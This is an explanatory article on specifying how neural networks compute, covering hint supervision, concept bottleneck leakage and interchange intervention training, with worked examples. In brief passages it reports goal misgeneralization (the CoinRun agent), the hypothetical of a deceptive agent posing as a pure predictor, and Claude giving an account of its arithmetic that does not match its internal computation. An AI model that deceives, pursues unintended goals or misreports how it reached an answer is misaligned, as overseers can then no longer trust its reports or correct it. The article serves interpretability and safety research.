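# Specifying how a model should compute rather than only what it should output

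## Why correct outputs do not settle how a network computes

Engineers usually train a neural network by giving it inputs, comparing its outputs with the right ones, and adjusting it until the two agree. This method does not specify how the network should get from input to output. A process-level target is a requirement, in training or in design, on how a network computes, in addition to what it outputs. The designer writes the desired procedure down as a target algorithm, either as a program or as a more schematic description, and then tries to obtain a network that carries it out.

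People want to specify how a network computes because the network might then behave better in situations that training did not cover, and because its workings might be easier to check. These reasons are separate, since correct outputs leave the algorithm undetermined in two different ways.

### Weights, activations and training

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its weights are numbers that stay fixed from one input to the next, and training adjusts them. Its activations are the intermediate results that it computes afresh for each input. A toy network with one input x, one activation h and one output y needs only two weights:

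h = w₁ · x  and  y = w₂ · h

Real networks can have billions of weights, with nonlinear steps between the layers, but training works the same way. Gradient descent, the standard method, starts from arbitrary weights, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the input is 3, the right answer is 6 and the loss is (y − 6)². With both weights at 1, the output is 3 and the loss is 9. The slope of the loss is −18 for each weight, so a step of one hundredth of the slope raises both weights to 1.18 and the output to about 4.18. Further steps bring both weights to about 1.41 and the output to 6.

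The loss depends on the output y but not on the hidden activation h. Any two weights whose product is 2, such as 1 and 2 or 4 and 0.5, will double every input when applied in sequence. On the input 3, the first pair produces a hidden activation of 3 and the second produces 12, but the loss is zero for both. The pair that gradient descent reaches depends on the initial weights.

In ordinary software, a person writes the instructions. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) points out that in machine learning, gradient descent sets the weights instead, and that developers train and test the model on specific cases, which is a poor way to establish that it handles everything it should. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its researchers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

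### Programs that agree only on the training data

A program that doubles its input and one that squares it both return 0 when given 0 and 4 when given 2. If those are the only training examples, both programs fit perfectly. Given 3, the first returns 6 and the second returns 9, so the choice between them affects outputs on inputs outside the training examples.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation. They trained 270 small transformers (the network design behind today's language models) to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones. Each of the million training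 strings satisfied both rules or neither, and all the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

The next test used strings such as `())(`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. One cluster of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, consistent with the counting rule, and another mostly rejected them. Networks with a single layer never learned the nesting rule. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the training settings and the random starting point.

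A third, small cluster followed a shortcut that the experimenters had not planned, which was to accept any string that begins with an opening parenthesis. These networks cannot have used the shortcut on familiar strings, since it mislabels half of the ones they should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the networks suppress it only on familiar data. If they are right, a network may not have learned a single algorithm, because it can use different procedures on different data.

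Goal misgeneralization is the version of this problem in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. In the CoinRun experiment, for instance, researchers trained an agent on game levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right.

Here, a process-level target could in principle change what a system does by ruling out the unwanted rival algorithm. To set such a target, the designer must know which algorithm is right and be able to write down at least part of it.

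### Programs that agree everywhere

Two programs can add up the whole numbers from 1 to n in different ways. One uses a loop to keep a running total, which for n = 4 goes 1, 3, 6, 10. The other uses the formula n(n + 1)/2, which multiplies 4 × 5 to get 20 and halves it to get 10. They return the same answer for every n, so testing their outputs can't tell them apart, even though the loop needs more additions as n grows and the formula doesn't. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) gives a starker example, for the problem of connecting all the points of a network with the smallest total edge weight. A fast method and a brute-force search give identical answers but have very different running times.

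The loop and the formula differ in how much computation they take and in how they respond to interference halfway through. A causal model makes the second difference precise. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we set the loop's running total to 100 after the second step, the program goes on to add 3 and 4 and returns 107. The formula has no running total to set, but it does have a product, and setting that to 30 makes it return 15.

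A neural network is itself a causal model whose variables are its activations and whose mechanisms are set by its weights, so the same kind of experiment works on it. Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found intermediate activations that represented Texas. When they replaced these with activations that represented California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model identifies the state before the capital, because a memorised answer to the whole question would not have changed.

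Geiger and colleagues observe that, in a sense, people already know every causal fact about a network, since they can read off each weight and activation. But billions of multiplications explain nothing to a human reader. The useful description lies between those multiplications and the input-output table, at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level. An algorithm describes the network faithfully if matched interventions on the algorithm and the network always have the same effect, a relation called causal abstraction.

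Choosing that level is not a neutral act, as a dispute over modular addition shows. The task is to add two numbers on a clock face with 59 hours. It has only 3,481 possible inputs, so anyone can check them all. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that networks trained on it find two different algorithms. Both place each number at an angle on a circle. The "Clock" adds the two angles. The "Pizza" averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and works out which slice that point is in. The two predict different scores for a candidate answer c to the sum of a and b, where w is a constant that sets the spacing on the circle:

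Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The shared factor equals 1 for the right answer, so the Clock gives that answer the same score for every pair, while the Pizza's score depends on how far apart a and b are. Attention is the step in which a transformer mixes information from different input positions. In a network with its attention held constant, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in scores once the researchers isolated a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. A network with ordinary attention looked like a Clock.

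Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined two of the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one of each type. When they looked at whole groups of neurons together, the inputs to those neurons formed the same disc in both networks. They conclude that the two designs run the same algorithm and that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about how much detail belongs to "the algorithm". On the second question, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no way of sorting programs into equivalent groups captures what people mean by the same algorithm. Anyone who sets a process-level target therefore has to specify which variables count and which details may be left to training.

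When two algorithms agree on every input, choosing between them cannot change the finished system's answers as long as the weights stay fixed, but it does change how well people can inspect and predict the system. Further training can make the answers differ. The toy network described earlier can double its input with weights 1 and 2 or with weights 4 and 0.5. If each version takes one more training step, of the same size as before, towards the answer 3 for the input 1, the first then returns about 2.10 and the second about 2.33, although both returned 2 before the step.

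*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull by computing the colour of each point from its coordinates. People bred one on a website by picking the images they liked over many generations, and gradient descent trained the other to copy the result. Changing a single weight in the bred network could adjust the height of the mouth and leave a recognisable skull, whereas changing any weight in the copy smeared the picture. Kumar and colleagues think that this kind of disorder also harms later learning in large models. The comparison makes that plausible, but varying the weights of a small drawing network is far from a test of it.

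Nobody can test a large language model on every input. Two candidate algorithms that have given the same outputs so far may always do so, or may differ on the next unusual request, and the outputs collected so far are not enough to determine which.

### How much to specify

Designers can specify part of how a model computes without writing the complete program. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, describes a range of options in its February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. The range runs from a developer who is "happy with any learned algorithm" that gives the right outputs on the given inputs to one who knows how to write the program by hand. In between is a "vast territory" for people who want to specify more than input and output but will accept less than complete control. In Goodfire's view, how tight the specification should be depends on how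 well the developer understands the task. Goodfire places its own work, which steers what a network learns from each training example, in that middle ground and says it does not want to hard-wire human preconceptions.

In 2021 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that anyone building an advanced system should be able to tell a "training story" about it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) divides this story into two parts. The training goal describes mechanistically what the developer wants the model to do internally, and the training rationale gives the reasons for believing that training will produce such a model. The 2023 paper's own goal is a model that purely predicts, rather than a deceptive agent posing as a predictor. Both might produce the same text throughout training, so a goal stated in terms of outputs would not distinguish them.

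A training goal becomes a process-level target only when something in the training or the design enforces it. There are several ways to do this, and the nesting rule for parentheses can illustrate all of them.

- The designer can name values that the network must compute. Certain activations would have to hold the number of openings minus closings so far, which for `())(` runs 1, 0, −1, 0.
- A target can fix causal structure, meaning what depends on what. Suppose the algorithm has a variable for "the count has gone below zero". Switching it from yes to no for `())(` turns a rejection into an acceptance, and switching the matching activations in the network should do the same.
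- A division of labour gives jobs to parts. One part keeps the count; another sees only the count and delivers the verdict.
- With a full program, the designer writes out the whole rule and calculates the weights from it, with no learning from data. The result is a compiled network.
- A ban forbids the use of some concept and leaves the rest to training. Here it might stop the first symbol from deciding the answer alone, the shortcut that some of the 270 networks fell into.

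Specifying a network's causal structure requires more than naming the values it should represent, because a network can represent a quantity without using it as expected. Li and colleagues found components in their transformers that tracked violations of the nesting rule. The presence of these components predicted which networks would follow the rule on new strings. But disabling them showed that some types had been making the networks less likely to follow it.

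### Grading written reasoning

Process supervision grades or supplies the reasoning steps that a language model writes before it answers, whereas outcome supervision uses only the final answer. Despite its name, process supervision is not a process-level target.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two on grade-school arithmetic problems. A model trained on final answers alone got 23.5% of them wrong, and one trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong, which is hardly a difference. But among the solutions with correct answers, 19.8% from the first model contained a faulty step, against 11.4% from the second. (The human raters disagreed a good deal, so both of the latter figures are rough.)

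In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) worked on harder mathematics at a larger scale, with about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They used the labels to train a reward model, a separate network that scores solutions, but not to train the model that wrote the solutions. Choosing the highest-scored of many attempts at each problem solved 78.2% of 500 test problems, and the reward model trained on step labels did better than one trained on final answers.

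According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), most reinforcement learning for reasoning still rewards only outcomes, and rewarding individual steps can make training less stable and the reasoning needlessly long. The paper also credits step-level feedback with more faithful reasoning, but a grader who sees only text can judge whether a step is correct and cannot tell whether the model computed its answer that way.

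A model can give a correct answer and a valid explanation that doesn't describe how it computed the answer. Anthropic found that when Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out steps, one path through the network estimates the sum while another computes the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add the numbers but not the one Anthropic found in the network.

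Uesato and colleagues also warned that the written steps in their own method need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the activations. Written steps do have some influence on the computation, since a language model reads its own earlier words as it produces the next one. Uesato and colleagues make an exception for strictly modular systems, which split the reasoning into separate steps and pass text from one to the next. In these systems, the text does carry the computation between modules, but the computation inside each module is no more constrained than in other systems.

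## Supervising intermediate values with hints and concept layers

The simplest process-level target adds a second penalty to the training loss. The designer chooses some intermediate values and attaches a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the network's activations. Training then penalises wrong answers and also penalises activations from which the probe cannot read the chosen values. For a target algorithm with T steps, the combined loss is

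L = L_output + λ · (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T)

L_output compares the network's final answer with the right one, as in ordinary training. L₁ compares the value the probe reads after the first step with the target algorithm's value at that point, and the terms up to L_T do the same for later steps. The number λ sets how heavily mistakes in the intermediate values count, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training.

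### Hints from textbook algorithms

Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning train networks to carry out classical procedures such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route. Conventional programs already do this perfectly, so researchers can use them to generate as many intermediate states as they need. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) covers 30 such algorithms from a standard textbook. For each one, it provides inputs, correct outputs and intermediate states, which are called hints. Researchers train networks on inputs of at most 16 items and test them on inputs of 64.

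Breadth-first search, one of the 30 algorithms, works on a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. It finds every node that can be reached from a starting node. For example, a graph might have five nodes, with the edges A–B, A–C, B–D and D–E, and the search might start at A. The algorithm keeps one bit for each node, which is 1 if the search has reached that node. At each step, a node's bit becomes 1 if any neighbour's bit was 1 before the step.

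| Step | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rows are the hints. The output is each node's parent, the neighbour from which the search reached it. A is the parent of B and C, B is the parent of D, and D is the parent of E.

The network that imitates this holds a list of activations for every node. In one step, each node sends a message to its neighbours, combines the messages it receives and updates its activations. A probe then predicts the node's bit from those activations. Suppose that after the first step the probe gives D a 90% chance of having been reached. The right bit is 0, so the usual logarithmic penalty is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. If the probe had given D a 10% chance, the penalty would have been about 0.1. At test time there are no right bits, so the network works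 from its own predictions. It repeats the same update for as many steps as the graph needs, so a network that has learned the rule in the table should work on a graph of any size.

### When hints help on larger inputs

Early results favoured hints. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) trained networks on graphs of 20 nodes and tested them on graphs of 100. On shortest paths, a network trained only on final answers picked the right previous node 78.8% of the time. Supervising the intermediate distances as well raised this to 81.1%. Most of the gain came from also learning breadth-first search, which raised it to 88.8%. Three years later, the CLRS paper still called hints "fundamental" to progress.

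In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) found, by contrast, that removing the hints raised average scores on the benchmark itself for all three network designs they compared. The largest rise was from 51.0% to 60.0%, with better scores on 22 of the 30 algorithms.

Removing hints normally removes a stage of computation as well as the supervision, because the network no longer feeds its predicted hints back into itself. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, kept this stage and dropped only the supervision. Their network beat the standard hint-trained one on 14 of 18 tasks, scoring 90.7% against 75.3% on insertion sort. Adding a loss that pushes the network towards similar activations for any two lists whose elements are in the same relative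 order raised the insertion sort score to 98.7%. That loss is also a process-level target, though a loose one, since it specifies which inputs the network should treat alike without specifying the steps.

Hints did better with Hint-ReLIC, a more careful method that trains a network to take the same next step when irrelevant parts of the input change. In Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's comparison, it outscored their best hint-free version on 10 of the 17 tasks with scores for both. On finding the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, it scored 72.2%, compared with 42.2% for the hint-free version.

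*FloydNet* (2026) describes a network that keeps activations for every pair of items, and the effect of training it with hints varied widely by task. On depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up, the network scored 100% with hints and 75.1% without them. It also did better with hints at finding the longest common subsequence of two strings (95.7% against 86.1%), but much worse on binary search (24.7% against 94.5%). Predicting hints takes extra memory, so the versions trained with hints had 8 layers and the others had 32 to 80. Part of these gaps may come from that difference in depth. The advantage on depth-first search reversed on random graphs of 160 nodes, where the version with hints got 26.4% of the nodes right and the version without them got 60.6%.

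*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) reports the best average on the benchmark so far, 97.04%, with a network that uses no hints. *FloydNet* averaged 96.64% and took a third of its scores from runs with hints. The margin is small, but a stricter version of Mohsenvand's design solved depth-first search exactly on every test graph of up to 128 nodes. This version passes only yes-or-no comparisons from one step to the next, a restriction that served the purpose hints had served before.

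Hints may hurt because a textbook algorithm often suits the network poorly. Insertion sort moves one element at a time, whereas a network can compare all of them at once. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found that their hint-free network settled almost all of its output in the first few steps. A designer who only wants right answers on larger inputs has little reason to prevent this. Preventing it makes sense if the goal is for the network to carry out insertion sort, but the scores don't measure whether it does.

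### Concept layers and leakage

A concept bottleneck model uses the same kind of extra loss but also changes the wiring, so that the output can depend on the input only through predicted concepts that people have named. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as two functions in sequence:

ĉ = g(x)  and  ŷ = f(ĉ)

In one of their tasks, x is a knee X-ray, ĉ is a list of predicted concepts such as "bone spurs", and ŷ is the severity of arthritis. A doctor who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that value, and f then recomputes the severity.

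There are three ways to train such a model. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from its predictions. Joint training fits both together with the combined loss, where λ sets the balance between concepts and answer. Koh and colleagues found all three about as accurate as ordinary networks. Margeloiu and colleagues questioned joint training in particular in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). When they traced the predicted concepts back to the input, the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

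One reason to doubt the concepts is leakage, in which a concept value carries extra information that the designer did not intend. Suppose that five of ten patients have bone spurs, and that four of these five have severe arthritis. Of the five without spurs, one has severe arthritis. Anyone who knows only whether spurs are present does best to answer "severe" when they are, which is right for eight patients. Now let g produce these values:

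| Patients | Number | Value for "bone spurs" |
|---|---|---|
| Spurs, severe | 4 | 0.95 |
| Spurs, mild | 1 | 0.85 |
| No spurs | 5 | 0.05 |

All ten values are correct when rounded to 0 or 1, so the concept looks perfect. But f can put its cut-off at 0.9 and get nine patients right. It gets the ninth right because the second digit contains information about severity. If a doctor confirms the mild patient's bone spur and sets the value to 1, the answer changes from "mild" to "severe", which is wrong.

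Joint training favours this arrangement. Under the logarithmic penalty, lowering one patient's value from 0.95 to 0.85 raises the average concept loss by 0.011, while the output loss can fall from 0.50 to 0.25. The total loss therefore falls unless λ is above about 22. A heavier penalty reduces the leak but doesn't stop it, because g can make a smaller change. If g used 0.94 instead of 0.85, λ would have to exceed 200 for the total loss to rise.

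*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that sees the true concepts, which is ten percentage points in the example. Nobody knows the best possible predictor for a real task, so other measures test for the extra information directly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) takes the concepts least related to the answer and trains two simple classifiers, one on their true values and one on their predicted values. If the second classifier is more accurate, the predicted values contain leaked information. The paper gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps it to recognise men.

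*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by their leakage, which is how much more each predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, a version that treats concepts as probabilities scored 0.108, and an energy-based model, which scores how well an input, its concepts and an answer fit together, scored 0.002. Each figure comes from a single training run. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) had credited energy-based models with reducing leakage, but according to *Measuring What Matters*, the score is near zero because the model predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A leakage score therefore means little without a check that the model uses its concepts to predict the answer.

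Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before f sees it stops the leak in the example, but the model no longer gets the ninth patient right. Under independent training, g never receives any signal from the answer, so it isn't trained to leak. Neither method helps when the list of concepts is too short for the task. One remedy in the survey adds unnamed concepts to carry the surplus information, but people cannot read their values. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead limits which concepts may influence each other and the answer, and reports less leakage as a result.

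Developers have also built concept layers into language models such as Steerling-8B. A fixed list of named concepts is unlikely to cover everything that goes into choosing the next word, so the designer has to give up some accuracy or let unnamed information through. Blocking unnamed information is easier when the task is narrow. Mohsenvand added a layer that does this to a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. The language model reads statements about who is whose parent, and the layer chains them together, passing only yes-or-no bits between its steps. After training on at most 16 statements at a time, the combined system answered every question about ancestors correctly when given 1,000 statements, while the language model's accuracy on its own fell to 44%. Because such a layer has finitely many cases, Mohsenvand could also prove that the trained versions are correct for any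 number of statements, provided that the statements contain no cycles and the language model reads each one correctly.

### Present in the activations but unused

An added prediction loss has a more basic weakness than leakage. It doesn't ensure that the network uses the value it holds, and the parenthesis networks already showed that a network can hold a value without using it. Suppose the target algorithm computes s = a + b and then returns 2s. A network could keep two activations, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = 2a + 2b, with the probe attached to h₁ and the output taken from h₂. For the inputs 1 and 2, the probe reads 3 and the output is 6, so both parts of the loss are zero. But setting s to 10 makes the algorithm return 20, while setting h₁ to 10 leaves the network's output at 6. The loss cannot detect this difference because it doesn't measure the effect of changing h₁.

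Something similar happens in networks trained with hints. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found that a network trained on the steps of insertion sort barely connected its predicted hints to its final output, and they suggest it may treat the two as separate tasks. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) applied the output decoder of the benchmark's own network early. By the fourth step, the activations for 32 of 64 lists decoded to a fully sorted list, while insertion sort needed at least 14 steps for every one of them. The network had also learned its hints poorly. Mylonas and Spyropoulos followed training for only 1,000 steps, a tenth of the benchmark's usual length, so longer training might have improved the hints. But the early answers show that the network had another way to compute the output.

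Concept models have the same problem when predicting the concepts is only a side task. Koh and colleagues trained ordinary networks to predict concepts in addition to the answer. Accuracy improved slightly, but correcting a concept could no longer change the answer, because the answer did not depend on the predicted concepts. This kind of multi-task training also failed to produce the intended causal structure on a task in which one handwritten digit points to another.

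A strict bottleneck avoids this weakness because it has no h₂. The input can affect the output only through the supervised values, so a network that ignored all of them would give every input the same answer. If the values are also discrete, they have no extra decimal places in which the network could encode other information. A probe only reads the activations and leaves every other path to the output open.

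An open path can cause errors even when the network uses its hints. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained a network to perform breadth-first search. At each step the network received its own predicted bits, but it also carried forward a list of unsupervised activations. In 6 of 23 training runs, it reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on larger graphs that were deep and densely connected. On one graph of 1,024 nodes, the search was exact for 15 steps, but by step 17 the network had marked every node as reached. Resetting the unsupervised activations every four steps, while keeping the bits, repaired five of the six networks. Versions that carried only the bits passed this test in all 23 runs. On other dense graphs, they got only 69% of nodes right on average, because each node also received its number of neighbours as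 an input, which breadth-first search does not need. Without that input, the original design made no errors on either kind of graph.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, combined hints with a strict bottleneck. After every step, their network must reduce each node and edge to one of a small set of states. It keeps numbers such as distances in a separate channel that can only break ties between equally ranked options. Trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes, the network scored 100% on six tasks with graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. Because the set of states is finite, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could check every possible transition and so guarantee the result for any graph. The network did no better than earlier ones without the bottleneck, and it never learned breadth-first search perfectly without hints.

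This requires the designer to specify a great deal. Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a similar network for insertion sort, gave it the result of every comparison, and supervised each element's role and position, as well as whether the current element had found its place. After training on lists of 16 numbers, the network sorted lists of 128 perfectly. When they stopped supervising that last value, it failed on every list, including those of length 16.

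## Training a network to match a causal model

Researchers can test whether a network uses a value it holds, which a probe cannot detect, by changing the value and checking whether the output changes as it would in the target algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) made this test part of training in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. Their method, interchange intervention training, penalises a network whenever a change to its activations does not have the same effect as the matching change in the target algorithm.

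An interchange intervention runs a network on one input, called the base, while replacing some of its activations with those it had on another input, called the source.

### Swapping activations during training

The earlier network held the sum a + b in the activation h₁ but did not use it. On the base input a = 1, b = 2, setting h₁ to 10 left the output at 6, whereas the target algorithm gives 20. An interchange intervention makes the same change by copying the 10 from a source input such as a = 4, b = 6. Training can then treat the gap between 6 and 20 as an error, which it can correct only by making the output depend on h₁.

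The whole procedure has six steps.

1. Write the target algorithm as a causal model, and pick one of its intermediate variables, V.
2. Choose an alignment map, which assigns V to particular activations in the network. (The name has nothing to do with AI alignment.)
3. Draw a base and a source from the training inputs.
4. Run the causal model on the source and note the value of V. Then run it on the base with V set to that value. The result is the label.
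5. Run the network on the source and copy the activations assigned to V. Then run it on the base with the copies in place of its own activations.
6. Compare the network's output with the label, and adjust the weights to bring the two closer.

Written as a formula, the loss is

L = Σ Loss( C(b; V ← V(s)), N(b; A ← A(s)) )

where the sum runs over pairs of a base b and a source s. C is the causal model, N is the network, and A stands for the activations assigned to V. The arrow means "set to the value it has on the source". A causal model with several intermediate variables gets one such sum for each, and trainers can add the ordinary loss on unaltered runs.

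Step 6 differs from ordinary training in that the backward path splits at the swap. Gradient descent works backwards from the output to find how much each weight contributed to the error. From the swap, the copied activations lead back through the run on the source, and all the others lead back through the run on the base. The weights before the swap therefore receive two corrections, one from each run.

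This loss does not specify which numbers the activations should contain. A swap requires only that a value have the right effects, so training can produce any encoding that has those effects, whereas a hint or a concept label requires a value that a probe can read.

### A network that computes AND

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should answer "true" only when both are true. In the causal model, V₁ copies the first input, V₂ copies the second, and the output is V₁ AND V₂. The network computes

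h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂
score = h₁ + h₂ − 1

and answers "true" if the score is above zero. The alignment map assigns V₁ to h₁ and V₂ to h₂.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

All four answers are right. To test the inner structure, we pair each of the four bases with each of the four sources and swap either h₁ or h₂, which makes 32 swaps. After a swap, one of these values comes from the base and the other from the source. The causal model returns "true" if the input that supplied h₁ has x₁ = 1 and the input that supplied h₂ has x₂ = 1. Four combinations of inputs meet this condition.

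| h₁ from | h₂ from | Score at first | Score after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.18 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.18 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −0.05 | 0.13 |

At first, the network gives the right answer for only the top combination of the four. Each combination arises from two swaps, one copying h₁ and one copying h₂, so two swaps succeed and six fail. The network correctly outputs "false" on the other 24 swaps, so it matches the causal model on 26 of 32, or 81.25%.

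This is because the two large weights, 0.45 and 0.5, add up to 0.95, which is below the threshold of 1. The input (1, 1) exceeds the threshold only because each activation also receives 0.05 from the other input. In the causal model, V₁ does not depend on the second input.

Geiger and colleagues then made a single training update, using h₁ from (1, 0) and h₂ from (0, 1). No input produces this pair of activations, so ordinary training could never have met the case. The label is "true" and the score is −0.05, which the usual logistic formula converts into a probability of 0.4875 for "true". The published weights match a step of one tenth of the slope. That slope is 1 − 0.4875 = 0.5125, so the step adds about 0.0512 to the constant and to each of the two large weights. The small weights stay at 0.05, since their inputs are zero in this swap. The multipliers on h₁ and h₂, which were both 1,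 also rise a little:

h₁ = 0.5012x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5512x₂
score = 1.0231h₁ + 1.0256h₂ − 0.9488

All 32 swaps now give the right answer, and so do the four ordinary inputs. Each activation still depends slightly on the other input, but no longer enough to change any answer.

### From matched swaps to causal abstraction

The 81.25% is the network's interchange intervention accuracy. For a single variable, and a task with n possible inputs, the formula is

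accuracy = (1/n²) · Σ [ C(b; V ← V(s)) = κ( N(b; A ← A(s)) ) ]

The square bracket equals 1 if its two sides match and 0 otherwise. The function κ turns the network's raw output into an answer, such as "true" for any score above zero. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the formula gives ordinary accuracy.

When the accuracy is 1 over every pair, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network with respect to that variable. The later theory by Geiger and colleagues defines the relation more generally. An alignment there sorts the network's activations into groups that do not overlap: one for each variable of the causal model, and one for leftover activations with no counterpart. Each group except the leftovers comes with a translation from activations to values of its variable. Together, these translations give a function τ from states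 of the network to states of the causal model, and a function ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the causal model. The causal model H is an abstraction of the network N if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(state of N under i) = state of H under ω(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the causal model.

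Ordinary runs of the network determine how activations translate into values of the causal variable. In the updated AND network, h₁ is 0 or 0.05 on inputs where V₁ is 0, and 0.5012 or 0.5512 on inputs where V₁ is 1, so the first two activations translate to 0 and the last two to 1. A value such as 0.3 has no translation because no input produces it. If two inputs gave the same activation but different values of the variable, there would be no consistent translation, and the relation would fail for that alignment.

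Geiger, Wu and colleagues proved that a training loss of zero implies causal abstraction. The proof assumes that the loss is never negative, that it is zero for a swap only when the network's answer equals the label, and that the sum covers every pair of inputs. A sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero, so a network with zero loss matches the causal model on every swap, which is the definition of abstraction for the chosen variable. Abstraction does not imply zero loss, however. The updated AND network matches on every swap, but its loss is above zero because its scores are close to the threshold.

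Larger networks do not meet these conditions. The usual classification losses approach zero without reaching it, and there are far too many pairs of inputs to test them all. In practice, researchers have only high accuracy on a sample of swaps, and they disagree about how much that proves about a network.

### Digits that point to other digits

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In one, MNIST-PVR, each input is a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer. A top-left digit from 0 to 3 selects the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left, and 7 to 9 the bottom-right. The training grids never have a 1, 2 or 3 at top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 at bottom right. The task is used to test whether a network can handle these missing combinations.

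The causal model has one variable for the digit at each position and a rule for following the pointer. It does not specify how to recognise a digit. The network was ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network. The alignment map divided the activations of an early layer into quarters and assigned each variable to the quarter directly above its digit. Using layers nearer the output for the alignment did not work.

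Geiger and colleagues compared the method with two others that use the same causal model. Multi-task training attaches a probe for the digit to each quarter. Data augmentation makes new images by pasting a random quarter of one grid over a random quarter of another, and labels them with the causal model's output.

| Training | Test answers right | Swaps matched, training grids | Swaps matched, test grids |
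|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Multi-task | 0.00% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| Data augmentation | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| Interchange and multi-task | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |
| Interchange without typed swaps | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |

Probes alone did not improve the test answers, though they helped a little when combined with swaps. Even with standard training, the network matched the causal model on 88.80% of swaps on the training grids, probably because the early layers of an image network combine only neighbouring points, which keeps the four digits separate.

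The bottom row refers to what Geiger and colleagues call typed interchange intervention training. All four variables take values from 0 to 9, so activations can also move between positions. Suppose that the base has a 1 as its pointer and a 5 at top right. No training grid has a 2 at top right, but many have a 2 at top left. A typed swap copies the activations for that 2 into the top-right quarter of the base, and the causal model gives 2 as the label. This trains the later layers to return a 2 that comes from the top right. The early layers don't need this training, since they apply the same weights all over the image and produce much the same activations for a 2 wherever it appears.

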